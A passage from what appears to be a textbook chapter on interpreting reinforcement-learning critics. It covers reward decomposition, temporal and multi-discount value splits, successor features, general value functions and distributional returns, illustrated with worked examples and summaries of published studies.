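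If the tunnel used 4 of fuel instead of 2, the fuel difference would be −3 and $d$ would be 7. Treasure alone would no longer be enough, so the positive set would also include coins, for a sum of 8. Then $v = 8 - 2 = 6$, and the negative set would have to include both damage and fuel. The two sets would contain all four components, so the explanation would be no shorter than the full list. If $a_1$ is at least as good on every component, both sets are empty.

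A component can make up much of the value and still contribute nothing to the comparison. If both routes led to a treasure reward of 12, the difference in treasure reward would be zero.

Errors deserve more attention when a value is split, because errors in the components can cancel in the total. If a critic overestimates the treasure component by 5 and underestimates the damage component by 5, its total is correct but its explanation is badly wrong. The rollout test from the previous section also works for components if the simulator outputs the reward terms separately. In the example above, errors of about 1 in each component would be enough to change the sign of the fuel difference.

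### Finding faults in an agent

Some errors in a component are obvious without rollouts. For example, the value of a penalty can never be positive, but when Juozapaitis and colleagues trained the Hybrid Reward Architecture on Lunar Lander, it produced huge positive values for components that only subtract reward. They traced the fault to the optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that bootstrapping then amplified. In a critic with one output, the same error could have gone unnoticed because the total might still have looked plausible.

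MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version in their Lunar Lander agent, whose predicted crash penalty drifted above and below zero once the agent had learned to land. Constraining the prediction to stay negative made the values easier to read but did not improve the policy.

The researchers found another fault when they compared each component's predictions with its measured returns. Near the end of an episode, the landing prediction went flat although the landing return did not. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait, so the critic's input did not indicate how close the reward was. The prediction improved markedly after the researchers added an input that counts the time since the craft stopped moving.

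They also wanted to know which components actually affect the agent's decisions. For continuous actions, they define the influence of a component as the change in the policy's next improvement step when that component is removed:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert = \lambda\,\big\lVert w_i \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, $\lambda$ is a step size, and the gradient measures how fast a value changes as the action changes. The simplification on the right holds because the two totals differ by $w_i Q_i$. A component that adds 50 to the value of every action has no influence, because its gradient is zero.

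Influence doesn't always identify the component that won a conflict. If the action exactly maximises the total value and lies inside the allowed range, the weighted component gradients cancel. So when only two components vary with the action, their influences are equal, even if one contributes most of the value.

Their most convincing debugging case involves a two-legged robot that learns to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. This suggested that the agent had learned to stand still because moving usually ended in a fall. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by starting the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, the robots made significantly more forward progress early in training. They present these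 cases as demonstrations of a working method, since their agents eventually learned good policies on both tasks without the changes.

Both groups found that shaping rewards, the extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal, dominated decisions in Lunar Lander. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe a state near the landing pad where the risk of crashing should have mattered most, but speed and distance to the pad decided the action. When shaping dominates like this, its form is worth checking. A shaping reward equal to $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, as described earlier, leaves every advantage unchanged, so it should contribute nothing to the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. If it dominates that comparison, the component values are wrong.

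### What people learn from component values

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether component values help people with no training in AI. Its 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four map areas to attack at each decision. One group saw only the game. A second also saw bars showing the values of six reward components for each action. A third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an output, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored.

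The group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Across all groups, people who saw the bars scored higher than people who did not ($p = 0.012$). The benefit of the saliency maps was less clear ($p = 0.086$).

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent's estimates of future damage to friendly units were too pessimistic. The researchers traced the pessimism to decomposed SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own side at random, and the component values still reflected those attacks after the agent stopped acting at random.

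Predicting the agent's next move was harder. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy of middling strength, no group did better than random guessing. In one such case, the agent's own health mattered a lot, and everyone who had seen only the bars predicted wrongly. In another, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friendly unit. About two-thirds of the 19 who got it right had seen the bars. For three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some participants complained that there was too much to take in.

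In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of two reward components an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. One study had 127 participants and used a highway simulator, and another had 159 and used the game Ms. Pacman. Half of the conditions included component bars. In some conditions participants saw a random sample of states, and in others they saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks states where the choice of action matters most.

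The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS on its own helped only in Ms. Pacman, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall. It may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, success rates were 55% with both aids, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. However, the uncertainty ranges with and without HIGHLIGHTS overlap considerably, whether or not people had bars. In the highway study, people with bars answered better but felt no more confident than those without them.

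These results show that people can read an agent's priorities from a chart of component values, which is close to the task the chart was made for. They provide little evidence about whether the chart helps people predict behaviour. The agents also used the Hybrid Reward Architecture with a separate update for each component. Such an agent chooses actions by adding up these values, so the bars show what determined its choice, but they don't reliably show how much of each reward it will go on to collect.

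### Rewards without labels

Some reward functions compute several terms but return only their sum. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about a trained agent in plain language. When a question concerns expected outcomes, one language model rewrites the Python reward function to return a list of components and names each one. The system then runs the agent forward in a simulator, calculates and charts each component at each step, and has another language model describe the chart.

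Their test case is an agent that pumps water between four tanks. The reward penalises errors in the levels of two tanks and abrupt changes in the pumps. When asked about one moment in a run, the system reported that the agent was first correcting the second tank, after which both errors shrank. The best model chose the right type of explanation for about 97% of 90 test questions. That figure measures how well the system routes questions, not whether it splits rewards correctly. Users can check that the totals match by running the original and rewritten functions on recorded steps, but they still have to judge whether the names fit.

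Kim and colleagues compute their split from simulated rewards, without using the critic. The split can therefore describe the agent's future rewards accurately even when the critic is wrong, but it can't show which component the critic estimated wrongly.

If the reward code is unavailable, a neural network can learn a split from the totals. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose fitting several reward models at once, each with access to selected features of the state, so that their outputs add up to the observed reward. The difficulty is that many splits fit equally well. For any function $f$ of the state and action,

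$$r = r_1 + r_2 = (r_1 + f) + (r_2 - f)$$

and the component values shift by the value of $f$ in opposite directions. In the five-state example, state B's reward of 10 could be 15 and −5, or 7 and 3, or 10 and 0. More data on total rewards can't settle the matter, because all of these splits predict the same totals.

Lu and colleagues narrow the choice with extra requirements. Each component should use as little information about the state as possible, and the features used for one component should carry little information about the others. The splits that best meet these requirements are not necessarily the ones a person would name. In the Atari game Gopher, the player scores by hitting a gopher and by filling holes, but the total can also be split into points scored on the left and right of the screen, which depend on separate parts of the image. In their experiments on learning action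 values, Lu and colleagues supplied the true reward components and left learning the rewards and policy together for future work.

Lin, Yang and colleagues observe in *RD2* that most earlier methods for discovering reward components depend on the agent's policy. The names given to these components may therefore become inaccurate as further training changes the policy, even if the environment's reward stays the same.

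### Splitting by delay

A split by time needs no labels, because every reward arrives at a definite step. By the same rule about expectations,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} H_k(s,a), \qquad H_k(s,a) = \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{t+k} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

so $H_k$ is the part of the value that comes from rewards $k$ steps away. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train a network to output the first $N$ of these terms and one more number, the tail, for everything later. They call this temporal reward decomposition.

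The training target shifts the next state's outputs along by one place. A reward that is three steps away from the next state is four steps away from the present one. If $a'$ is the next action with the highest summed value, the targets are

$$H_0 \leftarrow r_t, \qquad H_k \leftarrow \gamma H_{k-1}(s',a'), \qquad H_{\text{tail}} \leftarrow \gamma\big[H_{N-1}(s',a') + H_{\text{tail}}(s',a')\big]$$

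where $k$ runs from 1 to $N-1$. The network has to match each target separately. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum to be correct, the individual outputs did not converge to the right values, as one would expect when so many lists have the same sum.

The table shows both splits for three of the states worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $N = 3$, assuming that all rewards in A and D are treasure.

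| State | Treasure | Damage | Now | In 1 step | In 2 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| B | 15 | −5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Splitting the value only by component doesn't separate A from D, and the damage in B is hidden if the split is only by delay. A critic can instead have one output for each combination of component and delay. For B, these outputs would show 15 of immediate treasure and −5 of immediate damage. Towers and colleagues suggest this combination as future work, and Kim and colleagues' simulated charts already break rewards down both ways.

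Towers and colleagues added the time split to existing agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. Each new network learned from the original agent's stored experience and imitated its policy, then continued training in the game. The new agents roughly matched the originals, scoring 399 against 387 in Breakout and 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and their total values were close to the originals'. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the original agent ran alongside the new one.

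In Space Invaders, the new outputs showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the rate at which the agent can shoot. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks and the later ones as low, wide humps. The rewards in these examples are either 0 or 1 after clipping, so an undiscounted expected reward of 0.8 at a step means an 80% chance of scoring at that step. Expected rewards don't distinguish one certain reward at an uncertain time from five independent 20% chances, since both can appear as a hump of 0.2 across five steps.

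Splitting a value by time also helps compare actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing instead of waiting raised the expected reward at one step and lowered it shortly afterward. The two forecasts then converged, so waiting would only have delayed the reward. Towers and colleagues interpret charts of these forecasts using their knowledge of the games, and anyone relying on a forecast should compare it with measured rewards at each delay.

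The number of outputs has to suit the discount factor. These agents predicted 40 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first 40 steps contain only about a third of the value ($1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$), and the rest goes into the tail. Having each output cover several steps extends the predictions further ahead without enlarging the network. For example, six outputs that cover five steps each reach as far as 30 outputs that cover one step each.

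### Values at several discounts

Another way to study timing is to train one critic with several value heads, each with its own discount factor. Subtracting the value at $\gamma = 0.9$ from the value at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives

$$V_{0.99}(s) - V_{0.9}(s) = \sum_k \big(0.99^k - 0.9^k\big)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{t+k} \mid s_t = s]$$

An immediate reward contributes nothing to this difference. The weight on a reward rises to about 0.71 at a delay of 25 steps and then falls slowly, so the difference is a rough measure of medium-term and long-term reward.

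A network can also learn the difference directly. Writing the Bellman equation for two discounts $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2$ and subtracting one from the other gives

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1)\,V_{\gamma_1}(s') + \gamma_2\, D(s')\big], \qquad D = V_{\gamma_2} - V_{\gamma_1}$$

The short-term value replaces the immediate reward. A critic can therefore learn a short-term value first and then a series of additions for longer horizons. Adding these to the short-term value gives the full value.

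As with reward components, all the heads must evaluate the same policy. If each head bootstraps from the action that is best at its own discount, the difference between two heads reflects both the timing of rewards and a change in behaviour. For example, an agent that discounts heavily might take a coin now, while one that discounts less might walk past it to a treasure.

A state's values at a few discounts don't determine when its rewards arrive. State D, which pays 12.35 after two steps, has the same values at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ as a state that pays 5.48 now and 6.90 after four steps. A third head at $\gamma = 0.5$ would distinguish the two states, giving 3.1 for D and 5.9 for the other.

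## Successor features and general value functions

A third way to split a value is by the future states the agent is expected to visit. If a state is worth 10 because a treasure room lies ahead, its value depends on the size of the reward in the room, how likely the agent is to get there, and how soon. If a critic stores rewards separately from predicted visits, we can see which future states its estimate depends on.

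### Counting future visits

The matrix form of the Bellman equation has the solution $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. If the reward depends only on the state, the matrix in front of $r_\pi$ contains no information about reward. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this matrix as the successor representation:

$$M = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$$

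The first term counts the present state, the second counts the state one step later, and so on. The entry $M(s,\tilde{s})$ is therefore the expected number of visits to $\tilde{s}$ from $s$, where a visit $k$ steps away counts as $\gamma^k$. A state's value is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward in the state visited:

$$V(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M(s,\tilde{s})\, r_\pi(\tilde{s})$$

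Take a chain in which the agent moves from the first state to the second and then to the third, after which the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits and the values for two sets of rewards are:

| From | Visits to first | Visits to second | Visits to third | Value with rewards (0, 0, 10) | Value with rewards (0, −2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
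| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

When the second state's reward becomes −2, the first state's value changes from 8.1 to $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.3$. The visits stay the same, so the agent doesn't have to relearn them. The two products also show how much each state contributes to the new value, with −1.8 from the second state and +8.1 from the third.

Some authors count visits from the next state onward and give each reward on arrival, as in the survey *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024). The first row of the table would then be 0, 1 and 0.9.

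An agent can learn $M$ from experience with the TD methods that train a critic. For each state $\tilde{s}$, the "reward" is 1 when the agent is in $\tilde{s}$ and 0 otherwise:

$$M(s_t,\tilde{s}) \leftarrow M(s_t,\tilde{s}) + \alpha\big[\mathbb{1}(s_t = \tilde{s}) + \gamma M(s_{t+1},\tilde{s}) - M(s_t,\tilde{s})\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each step of experience updates a whole row.

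The successor representation separates reward from prediction, but the predictions still combine the dynamics, the policy and the discount. If a rockfall blocks the path from the second state to the third, the third column is wrong for both earlier states. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 changes the 0.81 to 0.98. If the second state's reward drops to −20, the first state's value calculated from the table is −9.9, but as with reward components, this holds only for the current policy.

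The discounted visits also combine timing with probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.81 could mean a certain visit two steps from now or a 90% chance of a visit on the next step. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) describes the discounted visits, once rescaled to sum to 1, as a mixture of predictions for every number of steps ahead, with weights that depend on $\gamma$. Carvalho and colleagues note that the representation discards the individual transitions and keeps only their sums. It therefore can't show the order in which the agent will visit two states, or whether the agent will visit both in the same episode.

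### From states to features

A table with one column per state is impractical for a game like Crafter. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a list of features $\phi$, and assumed that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi^\top w$. The expected discounted sums of the features are the successor features $\psi^\pi$, and the action value is their product with the reward weights:

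$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \phi_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose the second state of the chain contains lava and the third contains gold. From the first state, the successor features are 0.9 for lava and 0.81 for gold, and weights of −2 and 10 again give a value of 6.3. On a map with a hundred squares, these two numbers could replace a hundred visit counts, but they wouldn't show which patch of lava the agent will cross. Splitting the value by reward label is the special case in which the features are the reward components.

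Barreto and colleagues note that the linear form does not restrict the reward, because one of the features can be the reward itself. But using the reward as a feature makes the split useless as an explanation. If the reward is the only feature and its weight is 1, the successor feature is $Q$.

The purpose of successor features was to reuse old policies in new tasks. An agent that has stored the successor features of several policies can compute how well each would do under new weights. In every state, it then takes the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of any old one by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the stored values. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and errors of up to 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2. They also note that the maximum over the old values is generally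 not the value function of any single policy. It is therefore not a prediction of the agent's return, which can be higher.

### Predictions about any signal

The same learning methods can predict quantities that have nothing to do with the task's reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, define a general value function by a policy $\pi$, a signal $r$ to add up, a rule for when to stop, and a final signal $z$ that counts once at the end:

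$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(s_k) + z(s_T) \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the time at which the prediction stops, though the episode may continue after it. The stopping rule gives a probability of stopping in each state. It can also represent ordinary discounting, since a discount of 0.9 has the same effect on the expected sum as a 10% chance of stopping at every step. The table shows some questions that fit this form; the second and third come from *Horde*.

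| Question | Signal at each step | Policy | Stops when | Final signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much reward will the agent collect? | task reward | the agent's own | with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step | 0 |
| How many more moves will the game last? | 1 | the agent's own | the game ends | 0 |
| If the robot follows this wall, will its light reading be high at the end? | 0 | follow the wall | the wall ends | the light reading |
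| Will the agent get hurt before it reaches the door? | 0 | the agent's own | it is hurt or reaches the door | 1 if hurt, otherwise 0 |

Sutton and colleagues regard a set of such predictions as knowledge about the world, because each has a precise meaning and can be right or wrong. The answer to the last question is a probability, so if the predictor outputs 0.3 for a group of states, about 60 of 200 rollouts from them should end in injury, with a standard error of about 6. To test the prediction for the wall question, the robot has to follow the wall.

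*Horde* gives each question its own small learner, and all of them learn at once from whatever the robot is doing. One prediction can also be part of another question. For example, a robot could define "near an obstacle" by the probability of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, learn to predict that probability, and then predict whether it will be near an obstacle at the end of a wall. According to *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012), earlier work had shown that a mobile robot can accurately learn thousands of these predictions in real time, but only about the policy it was following.

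### Action values computed from predictions

Accurate predictions describe an agent's future, but they don't necessarily explain its choices, because the agent may not use them. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, made this objection and designed an agent to which it doesn't apply. One network predicts the discounted sums of features that a person has chosen, and a second network computes the action value from those predictions alone:

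$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

The predictions $\hat{Q}_F$ describe what will happen if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its greedy policy. The design is circular because that policy is itself computed from the predictions. The algorithm trains the two networks on separate losses. The combining network $\hat{C}$ learns from the usual Q-learning target while the prediction network stays fixed, and the prediction network learns only from the features that the agent encounters. The reward therefore can't push a prediction labelled "fuel use" towards some other quantity that is more useful for estimating value.

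Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version converges to the optimal policy and that its predictions become arbitrarily accurate. The proof requires sufficiently expressive features and long enough intervals between updates of the target tables. It does not cover neural networks, so they tested neural versions on three tasks.

Two of the three test environments were Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The third was Tug of War, a two-player strategy game built for the study in StarCraft II. Players buy units for two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. The features included changes in the lander's velocity and the damage that each type of unit inflicts on each base. Over ten training runs per agent, the new design matched ordinary deep Q-learning on the first two tasks and did as well or better on the third. With 17 features,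 it consistently reached a win rate near 100% in Tug of War. An agent with the same layers but no training on the features consistently failed to learn, probably because it had to estimate value from only 17 intermediate numbers without feature training to guide them.

They also checked the predictions against simulated rollouts, and the errors were small by the end of training. In Cart Pole the error rose sharply at first. The untrained agent always dropped the pole almost immediately, so its future was easy to predict, and prediction became harder as the agent improved.

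To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, the method starts from the differences between the two lists of predictions. If the combining network were linear, each difference could simply be multiplied by its weight. For a nonlinear network, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that averages the network's slope along the straight line between the two lists:

$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b + u\,(x_a - x_b)\big)\, du, \qquad \hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i\,(x_{a,i} - x_{b,i})$$

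where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the predictions for the two actions. Suppose the value is 10 times the predicted chance of reaching a treasure times the predicted share of health left. A tunnel offers 0.8 and 0.5, for a value of 4, and a bridge offers 0.4 and 0.9, for a value of 3.6. Along the line between them, the slope for the chance averages 7 and the slope for health averages 6. The better chance of treasure therefore contributes $7 \times 0.4 = 2.8$ and the lower health contributes $6 \times (-0.4) = -2.4$, which together give the difference of 0.4. The minimal sufficient explanation described earlier can then shorten the list.

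Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in value. Many sets of weights meet this condition, because it is a single equation with one unknown per feature. Integrated gradients selects one set. The condition also doesn't require accurate predictions, so a sound explanation can describe a future that won't happen.

Some of their most useful examples explain an agent's mistakes. A Cart Pole agent near the right edge of the track pushed left, mainly because of its position. In the mirror-image state near the left edge, it also pushed left, towards the edge. The explanation showed that the pole's angle influenced this choice more than the boundary did, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent had rarely met such states in training. In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent after buying a single building while a large force attacked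 its bottom lane. The predictions showed that buying more buildings would have defended the lane, but the agent's value gave more weight to predicted damage to the opponent later in the top lane. The agent had never lost to this kind of attack during training. These explanations suggest remedies, such as more practice near the left edge and more varied opponents, though retraining would be needed to confirm the diagnoses.

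### A map of expected states learned beside Q

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, left the value estimate unchanged and recorded where it came from. Alongside the usual table $Q(s,a)$, their method keeps a map $H(s,a)$ of the discounted visits to every state-action pair that the agent expects after taking $a$ in $s$. Each time Q-learning updates $Q$, the method updates $H$ with the same learning rate and the same next action:

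$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[\mathbb{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

The map is consistent with $Q$ if multiplying its entries by the rewards $R$ and adding them up always gives the value:

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

Yau and colleagues prove that this condition holds after every update if both tables start at zero and the reward is a fixed function of the state and action. The two sides are equal at the start because both are zero, and they stay equal because multiplying the update for $H$ by the rewards gives the update for $Q$.

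The theorem does not show that either table is correct. Suppose the agent goes once through the chain with rewards (0, 0, 10), using a learning rate of 0.5. The third state's value becomes 5, although the true value is 10. Its map contains 0.5 visits to that state, although it should contain 1 because the agent is already there. Both numbers are half what they should be, so the map is still consistent with the value: $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

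This makes the map useful for diagnosing a bad critic. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, as its map showed, it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. Rollouts of the agent's policy would show how often that really happens, and comparing them with the map shows what the agent learned wrongly.

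In Taxi, a small grid game about collecting and delivering a passenger, the maps for the two best actions showed two different, equally good routes. In Cart Pole, the maps were more spread out than the actual runs. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent saw the state only as divided into coarse cells, and small differences within a cell lead to different futures.

The guarantee does not extend to deep Q-learning, because neural networks start from random weights instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues tested deep versions on Cart Pole and Taxi and found that the maps were still informative, but both tasks are small. The Cart Pole network needed 648 outputs even with the state divided into only 162 cells. In 2024, Towers and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown this method or a similar one to work in complex environments. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a small set of concepts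 instead, such as whether a chess piece is pinned, which would make the map a set of successor features.

### What can be recovered after training

Yau and colleagues also claim to prove that general methods can't recover this kind of explanation from an agent after training. Their proof relies on one example without discounting. The agent can go up or down from the start state, and the best total reward is 2 either way, so the start state's value of 2 doesn't show which route the agent expects to take.

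The example proves that a single value does not always determine the expected route. The formal theorem applies only to environments with more than one optimal policy, and the argument covers only methods given a single value estimate. The argument does not rule out recovering the route from the full Q-table, the network's weights, the policy or a simulator.

Even without tied policies, a full list of state values and rewards may not determine where the agent will go. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state with value 9 and no reward must lead to states worth 10 on average, but the list doesn't show which ones.

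Anyone who can run the agent can resolve this ambiguity by freezing the policy and counting its visits in rollouts, which shows where the agent will go. But rollouts can't reproduce the map from training. If two later actions are tied, two training runs can end with the same Q-table but different maps, depending on how each run broke the tie.

Yau and colleagues call the outcomes in the map "intended outcomes", which is a stronger claim than their method justifies. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter test: an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would have made the alternative just as good for the agent. In the chain with lava and gold, the alternative could be to stay in place and earn nothing. Staying would be as good as walking if it guaranteed the gold, but not if it guaranteed only the burns. By this test, the agent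 intends to get the gold and only foresees the burns. Yet the map contains more visits to the lava (0.9) than to the gold (0.81).

### When features mislead

A weighted sum of features may be unable to represent a reward that depends on a combination of them. For example, if a chest gives a reward of 10 only to an agent with a key, no weighted sum of the two features "at the chest" and "has the key" equals 0 when only one is present and 10 when both are. Lehnert (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise notes that a linear function may only approximate the reward, depending on the features.

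A nonlinear combining network doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one state leads to both the chest and the key half the time and to neither otherwise, while another leads to only the chest half the time and only the key the other half. Both states have expected features of 0.5 and 0.5, so any function of those features gives them the same value, even though the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 0. Adding a feature for being at the chest with the key fixes this.

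Rewards that the agent can collect only once cause a similar problem, which is part of the motivation for *A First-occupancy Representation For Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent takes a diamond worth 1 and stays on that square for ten steps, the discounted visits at $\gamma = 0.9$ add up to 6.5, so multiplying them by the reward gives 6.5 instead of 1. To avoid this, the features have to record whether the diamond is still there or count only the first arrival.

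Learned features usually have no fixed meaning because, for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\phi$ with $A\phi$ and $w$ with $(A^{-1})^\top w$ leaves every reward and value unchanged. In the chain, replacing the gold and lava features with "gold plus lava" and "gold minus lava" changes the weights to 4 and 6. The first state's successor features are then 1.71 and −0.09, which contribute 6.84 and −0.54. The total is still 6.3, but the contributions differ from the original +8.1 from gold and −1.8 from lava.

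Training the features together with their predictions can also make both useless. If the only goal is a low prediction error, the network can set every feature to zero and predict zero, which gives no error. A feature that is always 1 can also give no error, since its discounted sum at $\gamma = 0.9$ is always 10 in a task that never ends. Requiring the features to predict the reward rules out these solutions, but with a single task the network can still use the reward as its only feature.

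Forward-backward representations avoid choosing features by hand. They approximate the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous states, as a product of two learned vectors. $F$ describes the current state and action, and $B$ describes a possible future state. The individual coordinates are as ambiguous as other learned features, but the product of the two vectors is interpretable because it predicts visits to the future state, and researchers can compare those predictions with rollouts.

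Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that such predictions can be badly wrong when the training data are limited. In a maze task, the method overestimated the value of actions missing from the data. The predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller or worse, even though the resulting policies earned little reward. A version that penalised high values for unseen actions learned to reach both targets in an example where the original reached neither. In a walking task, Jeen also found that noisy observations in the input to $B$ made the agent misidentify the task, while noise in the input to $F$ and the policy made it misidentify its state.

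As with reward components, a researcher can fit successor features with clear meanings to a trained agent, but the original critic never used them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about simple models that imitate a trained policy: the explanation describes the imitation. Even if the fitted values match the critic's output on every recorded state, the critic might rely on the score display while the fitted features track enemies. A researcher could detect this by changing only the score display, which would change the critic's estimate but not the fitted one. The design by Lin and colleagues avoids the problem by computing the value only from features with clear meanings, but it requires training a new agent, and its explanations apply only to that agent.

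## Reading a learned return distribution

Component values and reward forecasts are still averages. In state C of the five-state example, where a coin toss pays 20 or 0, component values would show 10 for treasure, and a reward forecast would show 10 for immediate reward. A distributional critic instead estimates the probability of each possible return, so for C it should output 50% for 20 and 50% for 0. But the shape of a learned distribution also depends on how the network represents probabilities and on its training target, so some of the spread in a chart may come from these rather than from the task.

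### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $Z^\pi(s,a)$ be the random return after action $a$ in state $s$, so that its mean is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built a deep learning algorithm on the equation

$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z^\pi(S',A')$$

where the $D$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The randomness on the right comes from the reward, from the next state and action, and from the return that follows them. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

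Suppose a state gives no reward and always leads to C, whose return is 20 or 0 with equal probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the earlier state's return is 18 or 0 with equal probability, and its value is 9. The distributional Bellman equation passes both outcomes back to earlier states without averaging them. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, applying the equation repeatedly converges to the true return distributions from any starting estimate.

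The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites experiments by Dabney and colleagues in which dopamine levels in mice corresponded to distributional learning algorithms. The results led to the hypothesis that brains represent possible rewards as a distribution.

### Bins, quantiles and implicit quantiles

*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) points out that no finite set of parameters can represent every return distribution, so each method has to approximate. C51, Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, fixes 51 evenly spaced returns and learns a probability for each. For Atari, they set the range of returns from −10 to 10 after trying limits of 3, 10 and 100 and choosing the one that performed best.

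QR-DQN, which Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. Each of its $N$ outputs stands for a share $1/N$ of the probability, and output $i$ estimates the quantile at level $\tau = (2i-1)/2N$, the return that the agent falls below with probability $\tau$. For an estimate $\theta$ and a sampled target $z$, the loss is

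$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = (z-\theta)\big(\tau - \mathbb{1}[z<\theta]\big)$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for an estimate that is 1 too low and 0.1 for one that is 1 too high. The estimate therefore settles where 90% of the targets fall below it.

The version of QR-DQN that scored best on Atari uses a smoothed loss, which is an asymmetric squared error when the estimate is within 1 of the target, so its outputs need not be exact quantiles. For example, if a coin toss gives a return of 1 or 0, the 25% quantile is 0, but the smoothed loss is lowest at 0.25, a return that never occurs.

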